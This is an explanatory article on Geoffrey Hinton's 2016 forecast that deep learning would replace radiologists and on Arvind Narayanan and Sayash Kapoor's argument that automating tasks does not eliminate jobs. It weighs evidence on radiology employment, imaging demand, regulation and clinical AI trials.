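# Arvind Narayanan on Geoffrey Hinton's radiology prediction and the trustworthiness of AI forecasts

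## What Hinton predicted in 2016 and what happened to radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist and professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. His research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, helped make modern AI possible. He received the Turing Award in 2018 and the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning (the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers) would soon outperform them. Ten years later, American hospitals have trouble finding enough radiologists.

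Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, uses the episode to argue that AI's success at tasks does not predict job losses, and that AI experts are poor judges of other people's professions. He writes with Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the book *AI Snake Oil*. People also cite the episode in arguments about much larger forecasts, because Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn the public about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

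A radiologist is a physician who specialises in medical imaging, such as X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and ultrasound. Radiologists examine the images, report what they find and advise the doctors treating the patient. Some also perform procedures guided by imaging. A trainee radiologist writing in The New Republic in October 2024 described the training as four years of medical school, a year of general medicine, four years of radiology residency (specialist training in a hospital) and one or two years in a subspecialty.

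Much of this work seemed well suited to deep learning, which had become known for classifying photographs. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford professor who studies AI in radiology, told Quartz (2023) that the field had produced decades of good digitised images, which neural networks learn from. Reading a scan is also fairly structured work, and radiologists are expensive, so saving their time is worth money.

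### The statement

Hinton made the remark on 27 October 2016 at a conference called "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence". The Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups, held it at the Rotman School of Management in Toronto. Hinton was on a panel with fellow machine-learning researchers Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has already run over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop ..." he said. He said it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, because it would get a lot more experience. He added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already," a qualification that many retellings leave out.

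The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage pushed back and that he found the argument compelling himself. He now separates Hinton's prediction, that AI would take over the diagnostic task, from his prescription, that people should stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the prescription also depended on a good deal that he had not studied.

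Hinton also implied, without quite saying so, that hospitals would soon have little need of radiologists. He compared them to a coyote about to fall and added that there were plenty of them already. A commenter in the 2023 forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* turned this into a testable prediction that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, legal requirements aside.

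The five-year deadline fell in October 2021 and the ten-year deadline in October 2026. Hinton called only the five-year prediction obvious, so the 2021 result is the fairer test of his confidence, while the 2026 result is the fairer test of whether he was right in substance.

### Whether AI reads scans better

By 2021 deep learning was already beating radiologists on benchmarks, the fixed tests used to compare AI systems. Deena Mousa gives the best-known case in Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. CheXNet, a 2017 model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. But pneumonia is only one of hundreds of possible abnormalities that Langlotz told Quartz he checks for in a chest X-ray. He said in 2023, well over a year after Hinton's first deadline, that nobody had yet built an algorithm to detect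 large numbers of them and put them together. Around the same time, researchers gave an AI system radiology's board examination, and Dinerstein (2023) called the results "not pretty" in *The 'Artificially Intelligent' Radiologist Takes Its Board Examinations*. Hinton's prediction was wrong at five years, unless "do better" means doing better at one question at a time.

Whether Hinton was right is a much closer question at ten years. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, ranks more accurate and comprehensive image interpretation as AI's most significant contribution to medicine so far, citing randomised trials. The physician Robert Wachter, in *Premature Autopsy*, describes the design of a large trial in Sweden. Researchers randomly assigned roughly 80,000 women to standard mammography, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in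 which AI read each scan first. If the AI found nothing suspicious, one radiologist signed off; otherwise two radiologists read the scan as usual. The AI-assisted group found 20% more cancers, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. These are strong results, but they support a weaker claim than Hinton's, because radiologists still looked at every scan in both groups. The trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not.

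Most commercial products also remained narrow. Wachter describes a demonstration in which a system for arm fractures caught a break in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away in the neighbouring bone, because its developers had not trained it on that bone. Models also often lose accuracy on data from a different hospital, by as much as 20 percentage points according to Mousa.

In September 2026, a month before the longer deadline, the journal *Science* published a general-purpose medical imaging model from the Chinese company Alibaba, as 快科技 reported in *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, called it the first expert-level system of its kind. The headline begins "Hinton was wrong!", but the article's opening says that after ten years AI has not conquered the radiology department. So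 by the longer deadline Hinton was right about many particular findings, but it had only just become arguable that AI does better than radiologists at reading whole scans for everything they might look for.

### Whether training should have stopped

Nobody took the advice literally. Radiology residency takes four years, so if American programmes had admitted no one from 2017 on, they would have stopped producing new radiologists in 2021. That was the year of the five-year deadline, and software could not do radiologists' work. By the ten-year deadline, six graduating classes of roughly a thousand doctors each would have been missing.

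Some students do seem to have avoided radiology because of such predictions. At the 2016 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America, the radiologist Eliot Siegel worried that excitement about machine learning would hurt recruitment. Two residents had recently emailed him to ask whether they should quit, according to RSNA's *Not So Elementary* (2016). Siegel also predicted that the number of radiologists would rise, a forecast that has held up better than Hinton's. In 2020, Wachter writes, graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency places, which he attributes to students deciding that the career was too risky. The trainee in The New Republic knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. This evidence doesn't show how much of the dip Hinton caused, and the dip did not last. By 2024, the number of US students choosing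 diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled from its 2020 level. In 2025, Mousa reports, residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places across all radiology specialties, 4% more than the year before.

The advice was therefore bad at both deadlines. Better software alone would not have made it good. Kay Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that a doctor cannot safely hand a task to a machine without understanding the task well enough to notice the machine's mistakes. The past decade does not show whether a student who enters medical school in 2026, and will practise from about 2035, is making a good choice.

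### Whether hospitals still needed radiologists

Demand for radiologists showed no sign of falling at the first deadline. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of radiologists would grow by 4% between 2021 and 2031, faster than employment of physicians and surgeons overall.

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in a decade, according to Christoph Herpfer, a University of Virginia economist interviewed for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Caseloads grew faster, by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. In May 2026, the recruiting platform RadBoard.io counted 7,469 open radiologist postings, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days.

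Mousa puts radiologists' average income at $520,000 in 2025, over 48% more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Medscape study that found $571,000 for 2025, up 9% in a year. The two figures are roughly consistent if the lower one is for 2024, since $520,000 plus 9% is about $567,000. American consumer prices rose by roughly a third over the decade, so the real increase was closer to a tenth. Pay should have collapsed instead if radiologists' work was disappearing.

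The most quoted figure comes from the Mayo Clinic, a large medical system based in Minnesota. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, by the New York Times reporter Steve Lohr (2025), reports that Mayo's radiology staff grew by 55% after Hinton's forecast, to more than 400. Mayo is one rich and famous employer, and its staff grew more than five times as fast as the national workforce, so it illustrates the growth in radiology but is a poor measure of it. The American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body, expects the number of radiologists to grow by 26% over the 30 years to 2055, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. That is about 0.8% a year, slightly slower than in the past decade. The projection covers only the supply of radiologists, so it cannot show that hospitals in 2055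 will want them all.

*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones, 2026) describes a shortfall of about 600 radiologic technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Technologists operate the scanners and do not need a bachelor's degree. Hinton's forecast was about the physicians who interpret the images, so that figure does not belong in this list.

Demand for radiologists held up even though many AI tools for radiology became available. In May 2025 Lohr counted more than 1,000 AI applications approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Mousa counts over 700 cleared radiology models. But routine use has lagged behind clearance. A 2020 survey found that a third of US radiologists used AI, and a 2024 estimate put the share at 48%. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of respondents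 who had begun piloting or deploying AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

So far, the tools that work have generally helped radiologists do their job rather than replaced them, which is known as augmentation. Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist at Mayo, used to measure kidney volume largely by hand, with a ruler on the screen and some guesswork. A program she helped design now does it with a click and saves her 15 to 30 minutes per examination. She told Lohr she was happy to hand over the measuring, but not the interpretation.

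### How Hinton's account changed

Hinton substantially modified his view within months of the conference, after learning how many important things radiologists do besides interpreting images. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he still predicted that deep learning would match radiologists, but in another 10 or 15 years, which would be between 2033 and 2038.

In a 2025 email to Lohr, Hinton wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had not made clear that he meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He predicted that within a few years AI and radiologists together would do most image interpretation, and that radiologists would become far more efficient. This narrower reading fits his sentence about deep learning doing better, but not his advice to stop training people, which makes sense only if analysing images is most of what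 a radiologist does.

A year later Hinton said that he had more or less believed this. In Big Technology's June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two main reasons. Demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper and faster reading leads to more scans instead of fewer radiologists. He also had not known enough about the profession. His picture of it came from a former student with a medical degree who did not much like people and took a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

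Hinton kept the core of the forecast. He said that AI would end up reading nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted perhaps on a few very tricky ones, and that he had simply been "way early". This goes well beyond the partnership he had described to Lohr, and he gave no date, so nobody will be able to check it as they can the 2016 version. He also said that about a hundred systems for interpreting scans had federal approval, far below the 700 or more radiology models that the FDA had cleared, though some of those only sort worklists or draft reports. When the interviewer asked whether there would be fewer or more radiologists than today, he said he did not know for sure.

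Hinton also told Big Technology that he did not think of the remark as a public statement, since it was "just a lecture at a hospital". But the famous version comes from a conference panel. The organiser's page lists him on the panel, Gans watched him say it there, and a video survives. His memory may not be entirely wrong, though, since he says in the video that he had already made the same point at a hospital, to a cool reception.

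## Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that automating tasks does not remove a job

In 2022 Narayanan and Kapoor gave a general explanation for predictions like Hinton's in *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They don't mention Hinton or radiology, but write about deep learning researchers who kept announcing the end of various professions, many of whom sincerely believed it.

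### Why deep learning researchers overreach

Narayanan and Kapoor think the field rests on the belief that a new problem needs only new training examples, because the networks and training methods that worked on earlier problems will work on this one too. Someone who believes this has little reason to ask how problems differ, but Narayanan and Kapoor think they differ a great deal. They separate problems of perception, such as recognising an object in a photograph, from problems of judgement and from predictions about people's lives, where AI does badly. Neural-network researchers spent decades hearing what their method could not do and then proved many of the doubters wrong. This history has made them more confident, so they tend to dismiss new doubters as uninformed outsiders.

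Reading a scan is largely a problem of perception, so none of this gives much reason to doubt what Hinton said about images. But another complaint in the essay applies to his advice to stop training people. It says that developers neglect domain experts, such as doctors and nurses in medical AI, treating them as a source of labels for training data and otherwise as an inefficiency to automate away. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a technologist who announces the end of a profession to an inventor of the typewriter announcing the end of writers and journalists. The inventor mistakes typing, the part of a journalist's work that an onlooker can see, for the whole job.

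Narayanan and Kapoor concede that expertise sometimes matters less than experts suppose. Richard Sutton, who sat on the 2016 panel with Hinton, has argued that building human knowledge into AI systems holds back progress. They answer that Sutton took his examples from chess, Go, computer vision and language processing, where tasks can be narrow and have clear right answers. In car financing, their example of a messier problem, a team of data scientists struggled even to decide what their system should predict. Finding pneumonia on an X-ray looks closer to Sutton's examples, but someone must still decide what to do about the patient, which looks closer to car financing.

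They also complain about the gap between a benchmark and a working product. Machine learning has mostly been used to place advertisements and recommend products, where mistakes do little harm, so researchers got used to calling a problem solved once a system scored well in the lab. Most engineering products need another five to ten years after a successful prototype, because cases that nobody planned for keep coming up. If CheXNet, the pneumonia detector of 2017, was the prototype, a mass-market product was due between 2022 and 2027. Slow engineering can therefore explain why Hinton's prediction was early, but not why the job should survive once the product works.

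### From a new method to a changed hospital

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor base a theory of how AI spreads on the gap between lab and field. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies over decades. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people start to use the products. Most of diffusion happens only after that, as organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology.

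Each stage needs a different measure. In slides for a 2025 World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan lists benchmarks for methods, "uplift studies" of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final stage. Hinton based his view of how many radiologists the world should train directly on what he expected a method to be able to do.

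Safety slows the process wherever mistakes are dangerous. In *AI Snake Oil* (2025), a talk at MIT named after the book, Narayanan gave the example of self-driving cars, which took about two decades to go from the first successful demonstrations to carrying passengers on their own. Developers drive 1,000 miles, use the data to make the car reliable enough for 10,000, and then go on to 100,000. He expects other sectors to repeat this slow loop.

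Medicine adds its own obstacles. The FDA has to approve a device, the profession sets standards for using it, and patients can sue a doctor who relies on it too much, as Narayanan told the podcast Capitalisn't in *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI* (2025). In a September 2025 guide to their theory in AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. They also find that AI often speeds up steps that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints still hold up the slow ones.

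Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly, and they write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. Their theory is therefore hard to test against news about AI models and has to be judged by what happens in workplaces.

The economist Luigi Zingales, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that some people in Silicon Valley want to abolish the rules that Narayanan relies on. Narayanan answered that nobody could get away with removing medical-device regulation or malpractice liability. He may well be right, but if such rules protect radiologists, their jobs depend on politics as well as on the nature of the work.

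### Radiology and the task model

Slow diffusion only delays job displacement, the fall in employment when machines do an occupation's work. Narayanan uses radiology to argue the stronger claim that a job may be more than the tasks in it.

Many labour economists use the task model, which describes a job as a bundle of tasks that technology automates one by one. When a machine takes over one task, the worker keeps the others and may gain new ones, an effect economists call reinstatement. In the simplest version of the model, a job disappears when machines can do every task in the bundle and no new tasks arise.

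Narayanan's World Bank slides set out the model of jobs as bundles of tasks, then use radiology as a case study. He quotes Hinton's prediction, without the remark that it might take ten years, and notes that radiology is projected to grow for decades. This does not seem to be due to "any identified capability at which radiologists outperform AI", he writes, so perhaps jobs are not mere bundles of tasks. In a June 2025 post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Narayanan similarly says that radiology has embraced AI enthusiastically, that its workforce is growing anyway, and that the task model may therefore be "incomplete".

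Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a radiologist's job includes something that a list of its tasks leaves out. If the job were only those tasks, and AI matched radiologists at all of them, hospitals would need fewer radiologists. Narayanan knows of no task at which radiologists still outperform AI, yet hospitals have kept hiring them.

Narayanan also asks readers whether they could split their own jobs into well-defined tasks such that automating each task would automate the whole job. He suspects that most people will say no. Yet the same people find the task model plausible for other people's jobs, because they don't see the nuances of work they have never done. This makes the same point as the typewriter comparison and adds an explanation. The explanation fits Hinton unusually well, since he had mistaken one former student's job for the whole profession.

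The test explains Hinton's mistake better than it shows that jobs cannot be automated. People know their own work best, but they also have an interest in believing that nobody could replace them. A travel agent in 1995, for example, might have sincerely answered no.

The premise about tasks is weaker still. Narayanan hedges it in the post with "AFAICT" ("as far as I can tell"), and it is true only if "task" is defined narrowly. Advising other doctors and performing image-guided procedures are tasks too, and so is reading a whole scan for anything that might be wrong, which no AI system could plausibly do at an expert's level in June 2025. If radiologists were still better than AI at these tasks, the ordinary task model is enough to explain why hospitals kept hiring them.

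A weaker version of the claim is still defensible, which is that jobs are more than the tasks anyone has managed to list. On this reading, the mistake is to treat a short list of measurable tasks as the whole job. Two months before the post, at the MIT talk, the economist Daron Acemoglu said that every job is a very complex bundle of tasks, and that automating it takes a great deal of tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people have but cannot easily write down. Narayanan said he agreed "100%". His agreement is hard to reconcile with the idea that jobs are more than bundles of tasks, but it fits the weaker version well. The wording of the post also supports the weaker version, since Narayanan writes of "identified" and "well-defined" tasks.

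Automating tasks could also fail to remove a job because the tasks are hard to separate. In *Messy Jobs* (2026), the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu also treat a job as a bundle of tasks, but stress that a worker must often do them together. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* applies this to radiologists, who detect an abnormality, check it against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, communicate the result and sign the report. A machine might do each step well and still not save a hospital much if a doctor has to understand the earlier steps in order to sign the report. The growth of the radiology workforce is equally compatible with explanations based on tacit knowledge, on tasks that are hard to separate and on a legal requirement for a doctor's signature.

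It is also unfair to blame the task model for Hinton's forecast. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, rejected Hinton's view of AI and work in Noema's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* in 2024, arguing that AI would change the value and nature of human expertise. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) explain that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes as well as how many. If machines take the simpler tasks, the remaining work demands more expertise, which pushes out less expert workers and raises the pay of the rest. If machines take the hardest tasks, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall. Radiologists' pay and numbers have both risen. Neither pattern alone would produce both increases, so something else, most likely rising demand for scans, must also have contributed.

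Headcount is a poor measure of demand. *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the supply of radiologists is artificially limited, so a fall in demand might lower their wages before it lowered their numbers. Wages have risen too, which supports Narayanan's claim that demand held up but doesn't explain why it did.

Narayanan's two lines of argument are in some tension. In the June post, he writes that radiology has "embraced AI enthusiastically", while on the podcast he describes medicine as extremely conservative about new technology. Both can be true if radiologists readily adopt tools that help them but hospitals hesitate to let software work alone. In that case, nobody has yet tested whether hospitals would keep radiologists if they were free to do without them, so radiology cannot yet show whether the job is more than its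 tasks or whether the diffusion of AI is unfinished.

### What would be left for people to do

If AI takes over more tasks and jobs remain, those jobs have to change. In their April 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that controlling AI will make up a growing share of what people do at work. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will be specifying what AI should do and controlling how it does it. He calls this a near-total redefinition of work and says the industrial revolution also brought one.

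A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, questions the comparison with the industrial revolution. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that needed their brains, but it is not obvious where they will go when machines replace brain power. Narayanan answers that people will keep the work of deciding and supervising. That is plausible as long as people do this work better than AI or insist on doing it anyway, but the industrial revolution is not much evidence for either.

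In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied the argument to software engineering, where AI is furthest along and few regulations limit its use. Their essay in AI as Normal Technology, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describes knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering, in which AI compresses the middle layer. They argue that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches some threshold of capability, and that most other professions are more cushioned from AI's effects. The software example answers part of the objection about radiology, because regulation can hardly explain why companies still employ programmers.

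The following month Narayanan showed the sandwich as a pair of hamburgers in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul (Fortune, 2026). In the "With AI" version, the patty is only a sliver and the buns, which stand for deciding and delivering, are bigger. So he thinks the outer layers will grow, not just survive.

In Lichtenberg (2026), *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*, Narayanan gives one reason that automating tasks does not remove a job: using AI responsibly can add layers of checking, supervision and verification. But he worries about "janitorial work", in which machines do much of the thinking while people monitor them and take the blame when something goes wrong. He hopes for work closer to operating a crane, which lifts the steel while its operator decides where the beam goes. The analogy illustrates human control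 well but tells us little about employment, since one crane operator can move what once took a crew of labourers.

Radiology's best trial, the Swedish mammography study, is also evidence against the claim about checking. The drop in workload implies that AI removed the second radiologist's check from nearly nine in ten scans.

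## Other explanations, and whether radiology is a guide to other jobs

Narayanan's explanation is one of several, and they have different implications for which other jobs are safe. Radiologists may spend most of their time on something other than reading scans, or demand for scans may grow enough to offset the time AI saves. The law may keep a human in the job. AI may still do worse in hospitals than on benchmarks, or hospitals may need more time to replace people. More than one of these could be true.

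### Radiologists do more than read scans

In Works in Progress, Mousa cites a study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012. They spent only 36% of their time interpreting images, and more on other work such as overseeing examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and reviewing orders for scans. Gans, drawing on Mousa's article, says that diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time. He adds that AI makes predictions, and that a prediction is only one part of a decision. *Prediction Machines*, which Gans and his co-authors wrote after the 2016 conference, lists five roles that would remain for people in medical imaging, including interpreting the machine's output and sometimes overriding it. The book leaves open whether radiologists would fill those roles.

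On this view the ordinary task model still holds, because AI has taken over only some of a radiologist's tasks. But the 36% figure is less reliable than it looks. A reader commented under Mousa's article that talking to colleagues took only 17.8% of the time, and that most of the rest was teaching and image-guided procedures, which not all radiologists do. The total also included meals. Langlotz (2025), in *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, puts performing and interpreting imaging studies at 66.7% of working time. He averaged two observational studies, one of 14 radiologists at three Canadian hospitals (apparently the study Mousa cites) and one of a single neuroradiology fellow, and he counted procedures together with reading. For a radiologist who neither teaches nor performs procedures, reading probably takes well over half the day.

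Even on the lower figure, hospitals would need 36% fewer hours of radiologists' time if AI did all the reading and the caseload stayed the same. The time radiologists spend on other work therefore explains why the occupation still exists, but not why it has grown. For other occupations, the hours AI could take over are a better guide to the risk than the number of tasks. A job is in much more danger if the work AI can do fills nine-tenths of the day than if it fills a third.

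### Whether demand for scans can keep up

Hinton's own explanation in 2026 was elastic demand. Mousa gives a precedent from the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. The median wait for an X-ray report on patients discharged from emergency departments fell from 76 hours to 38. Yet Mousa writes that no radiologists lost their jobs, and that American use of imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

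Demand has to grow a lot to have this effect. Suppose AI cuts the radiologist's hours per scan by a third. Total hours are the number of scans multiplied by the hours per scan, so the number of scans must rise to three-halves of its old level, a 50% increase, just to keep total hours the same. In general, if AI removes a fraction r of the hours per scan, the number of scans must grow by r/(1 − r).

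A one-third cut in radiologists' hours is a realistic figure to try, because Langlotz estimates that AI will reduce them by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He listed the kinds of AI that could affect a radiologist's work, estimated how much time each would save or add on each task, and multiplied the effects together. Most of the saving comes from software that drafts reports, which he assumes cuts interpretation time by 20%, and from software that sets aside normal scans so that no human has to read them, which he assumes could handle half of mammograms and 40% of X-rays. Many of the inputs are his own judgement, because nobody has measured the effects. He also regards the results as the upper end of what is likely, since few organisations will adopt everything on his list.

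Langlotz nevertheless concludes that growth in imaging will probably more than offset the saving. He cites a near doubling of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, over the past decade. That is about 41% per five years, a little short of the 49% needed to offset the saving in his central estimate. The total caseload has grown more slowly, by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, or roughly 17% per five years. The table applies both growth rates to his three estimates.

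| Cut in hours per scan | Growth in scans needed to offset it | Total hours if scans grow 41% | Total hours if scans grow 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 16% | up 21% | up 1% |
| 33% | 49% | down 6% | down 22% |
| 49% | 96% | down 28% | down 40% |

So if AI saves as much time as Langlotz expects, and the number of scans grows only as fast as it has in the past, radiologists' total hours will fall. That need not mean layoffs, because the drop would first ease the shortage of radiologists. But his conclusion that job loss is unlikely depends on slow adoption of AI or faster growth in scans.

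Projections for the longer term are lower still. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* cites estimates that CT use will grow by 25.1% by 2055 and the supply of radiologists by 25.4%. If the number of scans grew by 25%, total hours of work would fall only if hours per scan fell by more than 20%. According to the article, the demand estimates are too low because each scan now contains many more images.

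Researchers disagree about whether imaging has been growing. In Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists*, the economist David Cutler argues that lower use of imaging has helped to minimise a shortage of radiologists, based partly on research showing that use stabilised or declined between 2010 and 2016. The Neiman Health Policy Institute's *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (2026) replies that these data are out of date and that CT and MRI use has risen substantially since. The institute has ties to the American College of Radiology, which represents radiologists, but a co-author of the main study Cutler cited agrees with it on this point. Still, the older data show that imaging growth can stall for years.

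The recent growth doesn't look much like elastic demand either. According to the Neiman institute, the time between taking a scan and interpreting it increased dramatically over the past decade. Doctors ordered more scans even though the results took longer. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) points instead to an ageing population, since older people use imaging at least twice as much as everyone else, and to doctors who order scans to reduce their legal risk. Elastic demand may protect radiologists once AI makes reading much faster, but it doesn't explain well why they were still busy in 2026.

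Elasticity of demand also varies between occupations. Doctors can find new uses for cheaper scans, but a company needs to run its payroll only once a month, however cheap that becomes.

### Law, billing and malpractice cover

In *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, posted in December 2025, Ben West argues that radiologists have unusual legal protection. Patients may not use AI in place of a radiologist, medical providers may not bill for an AI radiologist, and malpractice insurance does not cover one. West checked ten AI radiology products at random and found that patients could legally buy none of them. Only one had a billing code, which providers could use only in combination with human labour.

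A commenter called titotal replied that the real threat is hospitals sending their scans to an AI company, since patients were never likely to buy AI readings themselves. West answered that the important question is whether the user has a licence, and that a business would be unwise to risk malpractice claims by doing without one. But titotal also suggested that AI radiology may be illegal partly because it doesn't work well enough yet. American businesses can't supply even eyeglasses without an optometrist's examination, and West agreed that AI radiology products are probably not more clearly safe and effective than eyeglasses, but called that a very high bar. If titotal is right, better AI will weaken the legal barrier too.

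The approval barrier was still largely in place in late 2026. The FDA can clear software that works alone, but it asks for much more evidence than it does for software that assists a doctor. According to Mousa, developers must show that an autonomous tool will reject any scan outside its competence. Healthcare in Europe describes LumineticsCore as the only autonomous AI product the FDA has cleared, while Mousa says there are a few and mentions this one by its older name, IDx-DR. LumineticsCore checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, which is not radiologists' work. Even Aidoc's First Read, which drafts reports for radiologists, was still "investigational" on 30 November 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026).

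West's small sample is still the most direct evidence on billing. In an RSNA press release, the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar calls the use of AI in American radiology "surprisingly low", and the release lists economic models that don't support AI among the causes.

AJMC (2026) reported in March that American malpractice law holds physicians responsible whether or not they used AI. Mousa found that some insurers cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and that one sells a clause called "Absolute AI Exclusion". But this barrier is easier to overcome than West implies, because a vendor that trusts its product can take on the risk that an insurer refuses. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, promises to compensate clinics for damages caused by the software's errors if they used it as the FDA label prescribes.

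At least one employer seems to think regulation matters. Mitchell Katz, a New York hospital chief, said in March 2026 that AI could replace many radiologists if regulation were dealt with, according to a second-hand account in Boles Blogs. Doctors are likely to defend the rules. AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results* reports that nearly half of physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey strongly opposed letting patients use AI to interpret radiology results without a physician.

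But a rule that a doctor must sign every report doesn't set a minimum time the doctor must spend on each one. If AI drafts let one radiologist safely sign twice as many reports, a hospital with a fixed caseload could obey every rule and employ half as many radiologists. The law can explain why hospitals still use radiologists at all, but they would need fewer of them unless AI had saved little time or new scans had used up the time it saved.

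### AI in hospitals and AI on tests

Many radiologists say that AI has saved them little time so far. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and calls himself an AI optimist, told Issue Number One that AI "adds complexity, it adds work". Langlotz says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that programs that detect abnormalities can slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false. At two Beijing hospitals, radiologists took on average 0.86 minutes longer to draft a chest CT report after the hospitals introduced an AI system for lung nodules, although the effect differed considerably between the hospitals. In 2021, *Workload of diagnostic radiologists in the foreseeable future* examined recent imaging research and predicted that more than 86% of the AI studies would increase radiologists' workload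 if hospitals put the results into practice.

The Swedish mammography trial is the main exception, but it saved time by dropping second readings. American screening normally uses one reader, so there is usually no second reading to drop.

Trials of AI-drafted reports test work that is closer to what most radiologists do. Aidoc's study of First Read covered more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays. Specialist radiologists rated the reports without knowing which had been written with the software. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%. These are large improvements, but the results are preliminary and come from the company that makes First Read. Neither this study nor the Swedish trial tested the software without a radiologist.

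An earlier hospital study, published in 2025, found that radiologists documented their findings more efficiently when they used AI drafts. Reviewers compared 800 reports and found no difference in accuracy. The model also screened 97,651 studies for unexpected pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. It flagged 72.7% of the clinically significant cases, so a hospital that relied on its flags alone would have missed more than a quarter.

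Results like this count against Narayanan's remark that he knows of no task at which radiologists beat AI. They don't refute it, because newer or more specialised systems may do better. In October 2026, for example, AuntMinnie reported on a system that matched radiologists at finding prostate cancer on MRI.

Langlotz gives a reason to keep radiologists even if Narayanan's remark is right. In an interview with Knowable Magazine, he imagines a program that finds 95% of the lung nodules on a CT scan, while radiologists find 90%. Radiologists would still catch some of the 5% the program misses, because people and machines make different mistakes. A hospital that wants to find as many nodules as possible should therefore use both.

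Radiologists have to recognise when the AI is wrong, which can be difficult. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, told AJMC (2026) that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made alone. Mousa describes a 2004 trial in which specialists who read mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Liability adds pressure to defer to the AI. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes a study led by Bernstein in which people considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if AI had found it.

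Good test results had already proved a poor guide to clinical value in mammography. The FDA approved an early form of computer-aided detection in 1998 after promising trials, and by 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of American mammograms. Researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies but detected no more cancer. Today's systems are much better, as the Swedish trial shows.

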